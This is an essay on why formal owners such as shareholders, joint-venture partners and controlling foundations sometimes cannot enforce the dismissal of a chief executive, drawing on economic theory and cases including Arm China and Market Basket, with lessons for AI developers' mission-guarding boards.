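# When owners lose control of organisations they formally govern: corporate, joint-venture and foundation cases, and their lessons for AI developers

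## What formal control consists of, and why it can fail

Nearly every organisation of any size has someone with formal authority over it. Shareholders own a company and usually vote in proportion to their shares, while a charity may own a hospital, or a church a school. Those with this authority can normally replace the people in charge. That power usually settles disagreements, but it can fail. A chief executive dismissed by the board may refuse to leave the building, staff may leave with him, or he may be back within a week, as happened at the AI developer OpenAI in November 2023. This matters particularly to OpenAI and its rival Anthropic because each relies on an outside body with the power to appoint directors (a nonprofit foundation at OpenAI, a trust at Anthropic) to hold the company to its mission.

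*Formal control* means the legal right to appoint and dismiss an organisation's directors or managers, or to approve its main decisions. *De facto control* means the ability to get the people and systems that run the organisation to carry out one's decisions. An owner can have full formal control but very little de facto control.

### Parents, joint ventures and foundations

In a typical company the shareholders elect a board of directors, the board appoints a chief executive, and the chief executive directs everybody else. A *parent* is any body with formal control over another organisation, which is called its *subsidiary*. The parent is usually a company, but it can also be a foundation, a church, a trust or the majority partner in a shared business.

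A *joint venture* is a company that two or more partners own under a contract dividing the shares, board seats and vetoes between them. The contract matters as much as the share count, because a partner with 51% of the shares may still need the other partner's signature to replace the chief executive.

A *controlling foundation* is a nonprofit foundation or charitable trust that holds enough votes to choose a company's board. It has no shareholders, and its trustees must follow its founding document and usually answer to a regulator or a court. It can control the company without receiving most of the profits. Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, distinguish control over an asset from a claim on the money it earns, and note that the two often go together but don't have to.

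A *mission lock* is a legal arrangement to stop owners or managers from abandoning an organisation's stated purpose. One example is a foundation's veto over changes to the purpose clause in a company's charter.

### From the vote to the obeyed order

Suppose a parent owns all of a subsidiary and wants its chief executive out. The details vary by country and by company, but the order of events is roughly this:

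1. The board votes to dismiss him. If the directors take his side, the parent first has to use its shareholder vote to replace the directors.
2. The company gives him notice in the form that his contract and the law require, and often owes him money.
3. Somebody files the change with the public company register, and the bank takes his name off the list of people who can sign for payments.
4. A guard cancels his pass. A system administrator closes his accounts and gives the passwords to his successor.
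5. His deputies take instructions from the successor, and the people under them carry on working.
6. Customers keep buying, suppliers keep delivering and lenders leave their loans in place.

Courts can enforce an owner's formal rights, but they have limited power to make employees and customers stay. A court can declare a vote valid, settle whose signature binds the company and order a former chief executive to hand over the keys. But employees can resign, and courts in most countries will not order a person to keep working for an employer. A court can also do little to keep a customer who has no contract for next year and would rather buy elsewhere.

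The steps also depend on one another. A bank that can't tell which of two people speaks for the company may freeze the account. Staff then go unpaid, and those who had no view of the dispute form one. A chief executive who still controls the payroll and the passwords can use them to fight the vote to remove him. These problems don't arise in an ordinary dismissal because everyone involved assumes that the others will do their part.

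### Authority as something subordinates grant

Chester Barnard, who ran the New Jersey Bell telephone company, argued in *The Functions of the Executive* (1938) that an order carries authority only if the person who receives it accepts it. In his view, people accept an order only when they understand it, are able to comply, and believe it is consistent with the organisation's purpose and compatible with their own interests as a whole.

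Barnard argued that organisations avoid chaos because each person has a "zone of indifference", a range of orders they obey without asking whether they are legitimate. The zone is wide when people get much more from the job than it demands of them, and narrow when they are barely willing to stay. Most employees also prefer not to be responsible for deciding for themselves, so they maintain what Barnard called the "fiction" of superior authority.

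For most employees, the dismissal of a distant chief executive falls well inside Barnard's zone of indifference, the range of orders they accept without question. It falls outside if staff believe it betrays the organisation's purpose, or if it threatens something they own, such as shares they were about to sell. Barnard also distinguished the authority that comes with a position from the authority people grant to someone they consider able. A board can appoint a new chief executive overnight, but staff may not respect the successor as they did the predecessor.

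Walsh and Brady (2019), in *Chester Barnard revisited*, observe that later writers cite Barnard as an early theorist of the firm as a deliberate hierarchy based on authority. This is a little odd, because he held that an order has authority only if the people receiving it accept it. Critics have complained that he made power flow only upward and ignored how often bosses coerce. He said little about boards and shareholders, but his argument extends to them easily enough, because an owner's order passes through several people before anything happens, and each of them has to accept it.

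### What owning the assets adds

Barnard's account does not explain why the zone is usually so wide. Economists have tried to explain this through property. Because no contract can list every use of an asset, Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, define ownership as the purchase of the "residual rights", meaning the right to decide whatever the contract left out. *An economist's perspective on the theory of the firm* gives the speed of a production line as an example.

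Hart and Moore reduce this to a single right, the right to exclude other people from the asset. The owner of a building decides who enters it, and the owner of an insurer's client list decides who sees it. This right also gives the owner power over people. Workers who need an asset to be productive will act partly in the interest of whoever can exclude them from it, because they will have to bargain with that person later.

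Their example is a luxury yacht with a chef, a skipper and a rich customer. The chef can learn a special cuisine at a cost of 100, and the customer will value the result at 240. The parties can't write a contract for this in advance, so they bargain afterwards and split the gain equally among those whose agreement is necessary. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef needs both the skipper and the customer. He would get a third of 240, which is 80, so he doesn't learn. If the customer owns the yacht, the chef needs only the customer, because the skipper is easy to replace. He would then get half, which is 120, so the customer's control of the yacht gives him a reason to learn what the customer values.

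Splitting the ownership of assets that are useful only together weakens everyone involved. In Hart and Moore's example, one person owns a yacht's galley and another owns its hull, so anyone who wants to earn something from the yacht has to satisfy both. A joint venture in which one partner owns the brand and the other owns the factory is in much the same position.

Two features of the example matter for owners who lose control. First, the chef's skill is worthless elsewhere because, as Hart and Moore put it, "there are no other yachts cruising nearby". If a second yacht in the bay would pay him 200 for the same cooking, exclusion from the first would cost him at most 40. What a person or group can get by leaving is their *outside option*, and as it improves, the owner's power over them shrinks. Second, the owner can dismiss people selectively. Hart and Moore treat this as the crucial difference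 between an owner and a customer, who can only stop dealing with the whole firm. If the workers will stay or leave only as a group, the owner loses this advantage and is in the same position as a customer.

The theory also assumes that courts enforce ownership perfectly. If enforcement is imperfect or takes two years, the person occupying the building has the power to exclude others, regardless of who the registered shareholders are.

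*Power in a Theory of the Firm* (Rajan and Zingales, 1998) argues that a firm can also create power by regulating access to a critical resource, and that this may work better than handing out ownership, because people gain from access only if they go on to make the right investment in the resource. The resource can be a machine, an idea or a person. If it is a brilliant designer, whoever decides who works with the designer has power over everyone whose career depends on that access, and managers, rather than shareholders, make that decision. Easy finance also weakens owners' control, because a team that can raise money in a month can leave and buy its own machines.

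### Owners who know less than their managers

So far the owner has given an order and others have decided whether to follow it, but probably more often the owner never gives one. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) calls the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over decisions "real authority", and attributes the gap between them to differences in information. An owner who doesn't know which project is best will approve the manager's proposal, because choosing without that knowledge could turn out worse.

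In their model the owner learns enough to choose for herself with probability *E*, and the manager does so with probability *e*. When she is informed, she picks her own favourite project, which earns her *B*. When only he is informed, he proposes his favourite and she can expect a fraction α of *B*, where α measures how closely their interests agree. Her payoff is

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B* − *g*(*E*),

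where *g*(*E*) is what it costs her to find things out. Take an owner who is informed one time in five and a manager who is informed nine times in ten. She decides 20% of matters and he decides 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%. On the other 8% neither knows enough and nothing happens. With α at 0.7 she earns about 0.70*B* before her costs, and more than two thirds of that comes from decisions she did not make.

The owner could learn more about the manager's projects. But the more often she overrules him, the less he gains from looking for good ones, so a sensible owner may choose to stay fairly ignorant. Aghion and Tirole list other conditions that shift real authority downward: an owner with too much to supervise, urgent decisions, and several owners who share the benefit of intervening or must all agree before they do. The last condition fits joint ventures and companies with scattered shareholders rather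 well.

This explanation is limited because the owner in Aghion and Tirole's model can always reverse the manager's decision, and nobody refuses. They leave resignation out of the basic version, but note that it would become relevant if the owner's preferred project could impose a substantial loss on the subordinate, as happens in a contested dismissal.

*Informal Authority in Organizations* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1999) examines owners who promise to leave a manager alone. It argues that such a promise never transfers the right to decide, because the boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision. The promise lasts because both sides gain from keeping it. So an owner that has let a subsidiary run itself for ten years may have every right to dismiss its managers, but doing so can still cause damage, because other managers who relied on similar promises will start to doubt them.

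### The owner's choice in numbers

Aghion and Tirole also consider an owner who lets a manager act first and can reverse him later, but does so only when more is at stake than she would lose by reversing him. A contested dismissal involves the same choice.

Suppose a company is worth 100 to its owner if it follows the owner's policy and keeps all its staff, and 80 if the owner gives way and accepts the chief executive's policy. Finding and installing a successor costs 5. Some share of the company's value depends on people who could leave, and the owner loses that share if they do.

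| Share of value that can walk out | Worth after dismissal if all of it leaves | Worth after dismissal if a quarter of it leaves | Worth if the owner gives way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90 | 93.75 | 80 |
| 15% | 80 | 91.25 | 80 |
| 40% | 55 | 85 | 80 |
| 80% | 15 | 75 | 80 |

Dismissing the leader gains the owner 20 from getting its own policy, less 5 for finding a successor, so the owner comes out ahead if departures lose it less than 15. A mining company, most of whose value is in the ground, is near the top of the table, and a consultancy is near the bottom. For organisations in the middle, the right choice depends on how many people carry out their threat to leave, which depends on what each of them expects the others to do. If 40% of the organisation's value could leave with its staff, the owner should dismiss the leader if it expects to lose a quarter of that value, and give way if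 it expects to lose all of it.

The figure of 80 probably makes giving way look better than it is, because it ignores later disputes, and the next chief executive will have seen how this one ended.

An owner with a mission weighs dismissal differently. Suppose a foundation thinks the chief executive's policy is harmful and scores the company under him at −20, however much money it makes. Under the foundation's own policy, it scores the company at its worth, as before. Dismissing him is now better even if 80% of the value leaves, because the foundation scores that outcome at 15 rather than −20. If the people who leave continue the policy at a rival and take a proportionate share of the harm with them, the foundation has to subtract another 16, which gives −1 and is still better than −20. Giving way is better only when about 96% of the value can leave, because the foundation then loses nearly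 the whole company and the harm continues elsewhere.

In theory, this makes a mission-minded owner much harder to threaten. But a foundation that funds hospitals from the company's dividends has less to spend on its mission when those dividends fall, so it weighs financial losses more like an investor would. Trustees may also disagree about whether the policy is harmful at all, and staff who sense this will press harder.

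### The cases that leave a record

The following cases come from companies, joint ventures and foundations. In each, someone with formal control came into conflict with the people running the organisation, or with others whose cooperation they needed, and enough of the record survives to show which steps worked and which failed. The cases include owners who won, because defeats alone couldn't show why some owners win and others lose.

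These cases are still a badly skewed sample, because most dismissals are obeyed, and an obeyed dismissal produces a short announcement and no court file. Suppose 10 of 1,000 dismissals meet serious resistance. If all 10 leave a detailed record, and so do 10 of the 990 quiet ones, half the recorded cases will involve resistance even though the true rate is 1%. The cases can therefore help show what happens once people resist, but not how often they do.

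There is a smaller error in the other direction. An owner who works through something like the table above and sees that the order would fail may never give it. The chief executive then stays, and the board minutes don't show that the owner has lost control.

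## Enforcing a dismissal: courts, company registers and seals

For a board's dismissal of a chief executive to work in practice, outsiders such as banks and suppliers have to recognise it. They can't judge whether the directors called the meeting properly, so they rely on something easier to check, such as an entry in a public register, a signature on file or a stamp on a document. A dismissed chief executive who controls these things can keep acting for the company until a court or an official intervenes.

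### Seals and legal representatives in China

Every Chinese company has a *legal representative*, the one person registered with the authorities as able to act for it, whose name appears on its business licence. The company also has a *company seal*, or chop, the registered stamp that makes its documents binding in practice. Companies often have separate financial seals for dealing with banks.

Under the National People's Congress' *Company Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), in force since July 2024, the legal representative must be a director or manager who carries out the company's affairs. What he does in the company's name binds it, even if he exceeds limits that the shareholders set, as long as the other side dealt with him in good faith. Replacing him takes roughly four steps:

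1. The company passes a resolution naming a successor, in whatever way its articles of association require.
2. The successor signs an application and files it, with the resolution, at the company registration authority.
3. The authority puts the new name in a public online register and issues a new business licence.
4. The successor shows the licence to banks and business partners, and takes over the seal or obtains a new one.

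Until the third step is complete, the company can't hold the unregistered change against an outsider who relied on the old entry in good faith. So a dismissed manager can keep signing contracts that the company must honour.

The second step matters most in a dispute because the incoming representative signs the application, so the outgoing one can't block it by refusing to sign. But the authority can also ask for "other documents", and none of these articles sets out how a company can recover its seal from someone who won't return it.

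The revised law does more for representatives who want to leave. Holthuis explains that a company could previously replace its legal representative but not simply remove his name, so someone who had resigned as a director could remain the registered representative until someone replaced him. Under the new rule, which Freshfields (2024) describe as an exit mechanism, a representative who resigns as director or manager also ceases to be the legal representative, and the company has 30 days to appoint a successor. This does little about a representative who insists that the board never validly dismissed him, because he hasn't resigned.

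Shareholders can contest a dismissal by asking a court within 60 days to cancel the resolution if someone called the meeting improperly, although the court should overlook minor defects that had no substantial effect on the result. If the court cancels the resolution, the company must reverse the registration. Directors removed without justification can also claim compensation from the company, and Mayer Brown's *A New Chapter* (2024) interprets this as the end of shareholders' freedom to remove directors at will.

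### Arm China, 2020 to 2022

The best-known case, Arm China, predates the revised law. Arm is a British company that designs the processors in most of the world's smartphones. SoftBank, the Japanese group that bought Arm in 2016, sold 51% of Arm's Chinese subsidiary in 2018 to investors led by Hopu, a Chinese private equity fund. The investors included two state-backed funds, China Investment Corporation and the Silk Road Fund. The resulting joint venture, Arm China, licensed Arm's designs to Chinese customers.

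Newspapers usually gave Arm's share of its Chinese joint venture as 49%, but TechNode found 47.33% in the company's registration. *Battle for Control of Arm's China JV Rages On* (Li, 2022) put Hopu's share at 36%. Neither partner had a majority, but together they held about 83%, and in 2020 they agreed that the chief executive should be removed.

That chief executive was Allen Wu, who had run Arm's business in China since 2009 and was the joint venture's chairman. Caixin's *U.K. Chipmaker Arm in Boardroom Battle Over China Venture Control* (2020) reports that the shareholders objected to facilities and partnerships he had set up without telling them enough, and to an investment fund he had started without the board's knowledge. Arm investigated after a whistleblower complained and concluded that he had hidden conflicts of interest and broken company rules, which he denied. The board voted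 to remove him on 4 June 2020.

Wu replied that nobody had convened the meeting lawfully. He was the chairman, and in China the chairman normally calls board meetings. But a lawyer whom Caixin consulted said that shareholders with more than 10% of the votes, or more than a third of the directors, can propose a meeting, and that half the directors can hold it without the chairman if he doesn't respond. A person close to the board told Caixin that a Beijing law firm had supervised the procedure.

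On 10 June Arm announced that Wu had been dismissed, and within hours Arm China announced that he remained in charge. That night the public register still named him as legal representative. He also had the company seal, which, according to Caixin, would let him block changes to the register.

Over the following months Wu used the company's powers to defend his position:

- He kept the seal, and Arm accused him of blocking technical communication between its engineers and Chinese chip designers, as Pan reported in *Power struggle at China joint venture of chip designer Arm continues*.
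- He dismissed three executives whom the board had chosen to replace him. The board reinstated them, and Arm China, which he still ran, sued them for the return of company property.
- He paid for his legal defence with company money, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg for an article in The Japan Times (2021). Arm China called the payments lawful and within its policies.
- He reportedly put his own security team in the Shanghai offices to keep out representatives of Arm and Hopu. The account in PC Gamer's *Arm China finally boots rogue CEO that's held it hostage* is second-hand.

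A minority investor, Ningbo Meishan, also sued in a Shenzhen court over the vote to dismiss Wu (Horwitz, 2020, *Arm China investor sues company, escalating CEO spat amid sale*). The investor's managing partner was a holding company whose legal representative had the same name as Wu. By April 2021 two minority shareholders linked to him had cases against the dismissal, and people familiar with the separate suits against the three executives thought those could take years. SoftBank had also tried to buy Wu out, but he backed away from signing settlements worth tens of millions of dollars.

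Arm's then chief executive, Simon Segars, maintained that ten months of the dispute had not hurt business in China. If he was right, the joint venture was still selling Arm's designs and neither side was under much commercial pressure to give in. The dispute did more damage to SoftBank's plans for Arm. SoftBank had agreed in 2020 to sell Arm to the American chipmaker Nvidia, a deal that needed Beijing's approval. It abandoned the sale in February 2022, citing regulatory hurdles, and prepared to list Arm on a stock exchange instead. The listing required an audit of Arm China's finances, which Wu's control of the company made difficult.

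On 28 April 2022 the market regulator in Shenzhen registered Liu Renchen as the company's new legal representative and gave him a new business licence and seal. The next day Arm, Hopu and SoftBank announced that the board had voted unanimously to make Liu and Eric Chen joint chief executives (Arm, 2022). Wu objected that the board had held no such meeting and that the company had never applied for the change in registration.

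Arm China's official WeChat account then carried a letter, supposedly from more than 430 staff, recognising Wu as leader. "We reject Softbank's control and insist on independent development!" it read, according to International Business Times' *Arm China Opposes Board's Move To Oust CEO*. The signatories also complained that they had earlier been assured the unit could list its own shares in China. It is hard to know how many of them meant it, because Wu's side apparently still ran the account and Arm had accused him two years earlier of creating "a culture of fear and confusion" among employees.

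The letter did not reverse the registration. A week later, Ye (2022) reported, the company was still complaining that Wu refused to comply with the board's decision, but the new management now spoke for the company. Wu and companies under his control filed several more lawsuits. Arm told investors in its 2023 prospectus that every case decided at trial so far had gone in Arm China's favour, though appeals were still possible.

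### What changed in those two years

The owners had the votes to dismiss Wu in both 2020 and 2022. The decisive change was that the Shenzhen authorities became willing to register somebody else in his place. The owners never needed to recover the old seal, because the authorities issued a new one. Wu's seal had given him power only while officials, and the banks and customers who followed them, treated it as the company's.

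Nobody in the Shenzhen government publicly explained the decision, but one of several plausible reasons is that Wu no longer had official support. Bloomberg reported that local authorities supported him in 2021, but experts cited in Pan's *SoftBank wins key corporate battle in China by ousting defiant CEO* thought he had lost his "political blessing" by the time of the re-registration.

The owners had also changed their candidates since 2020, when they proposed Ken Phua, a Singaporean executive well known at Arm's headquarters, and Phil Tang, a Chinese investment banker new to Arm. Of the new candidates, Liu was deputy dean of a Tsinghua University research institute in Shenzhen and sat on the city's political advisory committee, and Chen had led SoftBank's negotiations with the Chinese government. A Shenzhen official probably found it much easier to hand the company to Liu than to an executive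 from headquarters.

The collapse of the Nvidia sale may have helped, since removing Wu would no longer help an American buyer while the US government was restricting chip supplies to Huawei. A month before the re-registration, Arm had also transferred its whole stake to a company that SoftBank controlled, keeping a non-voting interest worth about 4.8% of the joint venture. These changes came so close together that the public record can't show which mattered most.

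The owners' victory was also incomplete, because they replaced the chief executive who had defied them but did not gain control of the joint venture's operations. Arm's 2023 prospectus contains the heading "Neither we nor SoftBank Group control the operations of Arm China". Arm China supplied about 24% of Arm's revenue that year, but SoftBank's affiliate could appoint only a minority of its directors. Arm had previously had trouble getting timely information and payments from Arm China. It believed it had solved the information problem but could not promise that the problem would not return. Governments were more openly involved in the later fight over the chipmaker Nexperia.

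### T2CN and ChinaCast

A clear majority of the shares doesn't solve the problem. GigaMedia, a Nasdaq-listed online-games company, spent about $42 million between 2006 and 2009 building a 67% stake in T2CN, which ran online sports games in China. In July 2010 it fell out with T2CN's chief executive, Wang Ji, over his future role.

GigaMedia told investors in its annual report that it believed Wang had the company seals, financial seals and registration certificates of T2CN's operating companies. It therefore couldn't register the resolutions removing him as a director of two of them, or as legal representative of a third. Without the seals those companies couldn't declare dividends or approve payments to GigaMedia either. It believed he also had the licence agreements and the trademark and domain-name documents, so it could not easily have started the business again elsewhere. (Danone's dispute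 with its Chinese partner Wahaha was over a brand in much the same way.)

GigaMedia sued in mainland China, Hong Kong, Singapore and the British Virgin Islands, but had recovered nothing by the time of the report. In GigaMedia's *Consolidated Financial Statements and Report of Independent Registered Public Accounting Firm*, the auditor identifies a "material weakness" in how GigaMedia had structured and monitored the investment, treating the episode as a failure by GigaMedia as well as by Wang. This seems fair, because a parent that leaves every seal and certificate with one manager makes him very hard to dismiss.

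ChinaCast, a Nasdaq-listed education company, lost control of subsidiaries that it owned outright. Its shareholders and directors ousted the old management in January 2012 after a boardroom fight. But the former chief executive, Ron Chan, refused to give up control and obstructed the audit, according to GMT Research. In March the new management learned that someone had shredded the paper files and removed computer records. After it hired a data-recovery firm, a dozen people broke into the office and stole six hard drives, according to ChinaFile's *Hard Lesson for China Concept-Stock Investors*.

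ChinaCast reported in a 2012 filing that it was still trying to recover the seals and business licences of two wholly owned subsidiaries. That June it applied to a Hong Kong court over assets it said had been misappropriated, including its private colleges, and one of its subsidiaries sued eleven people in Wuhan. Nasdaq suspended the shares and moved to delist the company. In December ChinaCast warned investors not to rely on some of its earlier accounts.

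ChinaCast differs from the other two cases because the new managers alleged large-scale theft, and people hiding a theft have a stronger reason to keep the seals than people who only want to keep their jobs. The case still shows that winning control of the parent's board can achieve little by itself. The new board had undisputed authority over the listed company, but it had to go to courts thousands of miles from its shareholders to recover the subsidiaries' seals and assets.

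### Delaware's summary action

In Delaware, where OpenAI's and Anthropic's companies are incorporated, Section 225 of the corporation law allows the Court of Chancery, the state's business court, to decide who the lawful directors and officers are without first settling the parties' other disputes. Such a case can go to trial within 90 days of the complaint, or sooner if it is urgent (McNally, 2017, *Be Careful What You Ask For in a Section 225 Case*).

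Many cases take longer. Three directors of Altumind tried to remove two colleagues as officers on 20 March 2025, and the court ruled seven months later, on 21 October (Will 2025). The first suits over Westech Capital's board reached the Delaware Court of Chancery in August 2013, and the court ruled in May 2014. An appeal followed, and by July the two sides were back in court over a new bylaw. Both rulings still took less time than the nearly 23 months between the vote against Wu and his replacement on the register. Delaware also has no single company stamp that one side can withhold.

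The court can issue a *status quo order*, which limits what either side may do with the company until the ruling. Under the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Salamone v. Gorman* (2014), whoever asks for one must show, among other things, that it will prevent imminent irreparable harm and that they have a reasonable chance of winning. Boards use these orders when they dismiss someone who may resist. For example, a committee of directors at the legal-services company Rocket Lawyer asked for one while suing to confirm the removal of Charles Moore (*Plaintiff's Motion for Entry of a Status Quo Order*, 2025).

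But freezing a company tends to favour whoever is already running it. A board would usually prefer an order making the dismissed chief executive hand over the passwords at once. Procopio's *When Governance Breaks Down in Delaware* warns that judges are reluctant to grant such an order while the facts are in dispute, because it could decide the whole case before the evidence has been tested. The dismissed chief executive may therefore stay in charge in practice for a while, under a judge's supervision.

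The court's powers in these cases are also narrow. It can decide whether a company validly issued or transferred shares, because that determines whose votes count, but it can't reverse a transaction. Kelly Barbey, a director, could keep a board seat only if the court unwound a corporate restructuring that involved Japanese law. The Delaware Supreme Court (2024) upheld the lower court's decision not to do that in a section 225 case.

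Like other courts, this one cannot make staff stay, and for some companies even 90 days is too long to wait. A research team with offers from a rival can leave within a week, so the judgment may confirm the board's authority after most of the staff have gone. The dispute at OpenAI in November 2023 ended before a section 225 case would normally have reached trial.

### How lost control appears in company accounts

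Accountants have to decide every year whether a parent company really controls each of its subsidiaries. If it does, the parent *consolidates* the subsidiary, adding its sales, assets and debts to its own. Most countries outside the United States use an international standard called IFRS 10 for this. Under IFRS 10, a parent controls a company if it has power over the activities that most affect the company's returns, gains or loses from those returns, and can use its power to change them. Rights count towards that power only if the parent can exercise them in practice.

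A parent with a majority of votes normally passes this test, but it may have to stop consolidating a subsidiary if it can no longer direct the business. It then removes the subsidiary's assets and debts from its accounts, records any shares it still owns at their fair value on the date it lost control, and reports the difference as a gain or loss.

GigaMedia, which followed American accounting rules, did something similar. It still owned 67% of T2CN but could no longer see its books, so it stopped consolidating T2CN from 1 July 2010. At that point T2CN had $12.9 million in cash that GigaMedia couldn't reach. By the end of the year GigaMedia had written off its whole investment and its loans, about $23.6 million.

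More often, an owner stops consolidating a company because the votes themselves have changed. According to its *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements*, the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC stopped consolidating Xintec in June 2013 because it could no longer cast a majority of votes on Xintec's board. TSMC kept significant influence over Xintec, and nobody seems to have defied it. Arm's transfer of its Chinese stake also had an accounting benefit, because Arm no longer had to recognise the Chinese business as a subsidiary in its accounts before it listed its shares, according to The Wire China.

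In principle, these disclosures could show how often owners lose control, and so help correct for the skewed sample of cases that end up in court. Nobody appears to have published such a count for listed companies. Searching accounts for the word "deconsolidation" would not produce one, because the term also covers businesses that owners chose to sell. GigaMedia reported two deconsolidations in 2010, one because Wang Ji shut it out of T2CN and the other because it sold most of its gambling-software business, on which it booked a gain of $79.1 million.

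## When staff refuse to accept a dismissal

Courts and company registers determine who may give orders, but they can't make employees come to work. Employees who object to a dismissal can resign, stop working or threaten to do either. An owner can usually replace one such employee, but may have to back down if most of the workforce acts together. Whether they do depends largely on what each employee expects the others to do.

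### Each employee's choice depends on the others

Suppose a company has 100 similar employees and its board has just dismissed a popular chief executive. One employee is deciding whether to leave, and expects a share *x* of her colleagues to go. Staying is worth 100 − 60*x* to her. This value falls as colleagues leave, because projects stall and the company's prospects get worse. Leaving is worth 60 + 20*x*, which rises as colleagues leave because she keeps more of her team.

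The two values are equal when *x* is 50%. If she expects fewer than half to leave, she should stay, and if she expects more than half to leave, she should go too. Her colleagues face the same choice, so the company keeps everybody or loses everybody. Staying together is worth 100 to each of them and leaving together only 80, which means that a company can lose its whole staff even though all of them end up worse off. (Loyalty to the dismissed leader would add to the value of leaving and make a walkout easier to start.)

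Offers from rivals, share awards and the owner's own preparations all move this tipping point:

| Situation | Value of staying | Value of leaving | She leaves if she expects more than this share to go |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special offers | 100 − 60*x* | 60 + 20*x* | 50% |
| A rival offers everyone a job at the same pay | 100 − 60*x* | 80 + 20*x* | 25% |
| Leavers forfeit shares worth 20 | 120 − 60*x* | 60 + 20*x* | 75% |
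| Leavers forfeit shares that lose value as staff go | 120 − 80*x* | 60 + 20*x* | 60% |
| The rival hires everyone and replaces those shares | 120 − 80*x* | 100 + 20*x* | 20% |
| The owner has a replacement team, so departures do less damage | 100 − 20*x* | 60 + 20*x* | 100% |

*Unvested* shares, which employees receive only if they stay until a set date, normally discourage them from leaving. But the shares will be worth little if the company falls apart, so they discourage leaving less when staff expect many colleagues to go. If staff think the dismissal itself has ruined the value of their shares, they have a reason to fight for the leader's return.

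A public letter changes what employees expect their colleagues to do, because they can count signatures instead of guessing. A named leader helps them leave for the same place. Without one, they may scatter across different employers and lose the benefit of staying together. A single employer willing to take everyone halves the tipping point. OpenAI staff had all three in November 2023.

Real employees also differ in how many colleagues must leave before they will. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter used the example of a crowd deciding whether to riot to show how much this can matter. In a company of 100, suppose one person will leave whatever happens, another will leave once one person has gone, another once two have gone, and so on. All 100 leave. But if the second person waits for two departures instead of one, the first leaves alone and nobody follows. The two workforces are almost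 identical, so neither a mass walkout nor its absence proves how most staff felt. An owner who expects a walkout can also do a lot to prevent it by dealing with the few people likely to leave first.

### Market Basket in 2014

The supermarket chain Market Basket is an unusually good test because its boards removed the same chief executive twice, 11 years apart, and the staff reacted very differently each time. In 2014 it had 71 stores in New England, 25,000 employees and no union. Its nine shareholders belonged to the Demoulas family, which had split into two branches. Arthur T. Demoulas had been chief executive since 2008, but the branch led by his cousin, Arthur S., held 50.5% of the shares. One member of that branch had voted with Arthur T. until 2013, when she changed sides and gave Arthur S.'s branch control of the board.

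*We Are Market Basket* (Ton, Kochan and Reavis, 2015) reports that nearly every store director wrote to the board in 2013 to warn that dismissing Arthur T. would do serious damage. The board restricted his powers that summer and dismissed him on 23 June 2014. It also dismissed two senior executives by email, including one who had worked there for 55 years. It brought in two outsiders as joint chief executives, one of them a former finance chief of Albertsons, which owned a competing chain.

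On 16 July headquarters staff demanded in writing that the board reinstate him, and gave it until 4.30 the next afternoon to reply. The new chief executives answered that the board would take up the demand on Monday. On 18 July most of the 200 office staff, 300 warehouse workers and 65 lorry drivers walked out. They made up little more than 2% of the workforce, but they handled most of what the stores sold. Commentators cited in OnLabor's *A Backgrounder The Market Basket Strike* thought the support of the drivers and warehouse workers was crucial, because empty shelves gave customers a second reason to shop elsewhere.

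Store employees mostly kept working, but picketed in their own time and urged customers to boycott the chain. Customers taped receipts from rival supermarkets to the windows. One supplier, which had been delivering 55,000 pounds of seafood a week, stopped doing business with the company. Within two weeks, sales had fallen by more than 90%. Lost sales totalled between $530 million and $605 million, according to an estimate in GBH's *The Market Basket Uprising, One Year On* (2015).

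The board dismissed eight managers by courier, set two deadlines for staff to return to work and held a job fair for replacements. Few people came to the fair, and the deadlines passed. By then the company had lost 18 executives and senior managers through dismissal or resignation, with a combined 702 years of experience.

Most of these employees had no better job to go to. Store directors had been there for 34 years on average, and the company paid 15% to 20% of a worker's annual wages into a profit-sharing fund. They feared the new board would sell the chain and they would lose much of this. So they went without pay for six weeks to get their old jobs back under their old boss, rather than leave for a rival. Such a strike can work only if the owner can reverse the dismissal.

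Here the owners could reverse the dismissal and be paid for doing so. Arthur T. offered to buy out his cousins, and the governors of Massachusetts and New Hampshire helped broker a deal. On 27 August he and his sisters agreed to pay $1.6 billion, nearly all of it borrowed, for the 50.5% stake. Arthur S. and his sisters had been trying to sell shares since 2010, so they had much less to lose by giving way than an owner who wanted to keep the company.

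The walkout was also less spontaneous than it looked, because somebody had thought about how to organise it. The Delaware judge in *DSM HoldCo, Inc. v. Demoulas* (Laster, 2026) found that Arthur T. had asked his top lieutenant more than once whether the store managers could be persuaded to lock the doors if his cousins dismissed him. Arthur T. denied any part in the walkout. The staff's loyalty was probably real whether or not he was involved, since few people give up six weeks' wages to please a supervisor.

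### Market Basket in 2025

After the buyout, Arthur T.'s three sisters together held about 60% of the company and he held 28%. He kept running it as before, telling directors that there was only "one boss". From 2019 the sisters gradually replaced his allies on the board with independent directors. The new directors asked for an annual budget, a succession plan and a say in large investments, but by 2025 they had got almost none of this.

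In April 2025 two of the directors heard that Arthur T.'s lieutenants were telling store managers to be ready to choose sides. The independent directors remembered 2014 and prepared accordingly:

- In January their future chairman had already sounded out a possible interim chief executive. He and a colleague also asked a retired executive whether staff would walk out, and he doubted it.
- They hired lawyers and three public relations firms before doing anything in public.
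- They formed an executive committee of themselves alone, so that Arthur T.'s remaining ally on the board would not hear of the plan and warn him.
- On 28 May they suspended him on full pay, along with two of his children, his brother-in-law and his main lieutenants.
- They left the remaining senior managers to run the business and brought in no outsiders.

The board announced the same day that wages, benefits and the profit-sharing plan would not change, WBUR (2025) reported. The board also warned that a work stoppage would hurt employees and the customers who relied on the low-cost chain, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2025).

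In *What's happening inside Market Basket?* (Chesto, 2025), two employees who supported Arthur T. described shouting at headquarters and colleagues leaving their desks in distress. They would not give their names because they feared for their jobs. But the stores stayed open, and the board's chairman told Chesto that sales were higher than in the same week a year earlier and that the company had paid its June bonuses on time.

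Arthur T.'s publicist ran a website and a social media campaign, and promoted a newspaper column calling for a boycott. Two suspended lieutenants visited more than 25 company sites to rally staff, until the company got an injunction barring them. In July the company dismissed two senior loyalists, one of whom warned in GBH's *Without Artie T, Market Basket executives fear a culture shift* (2025) that the chain would lose its culture of putting employees and customers before shareholders. No general walkout followed. The board dismissed Arthur T. on 9 September and made the finance chief interim chief executive.

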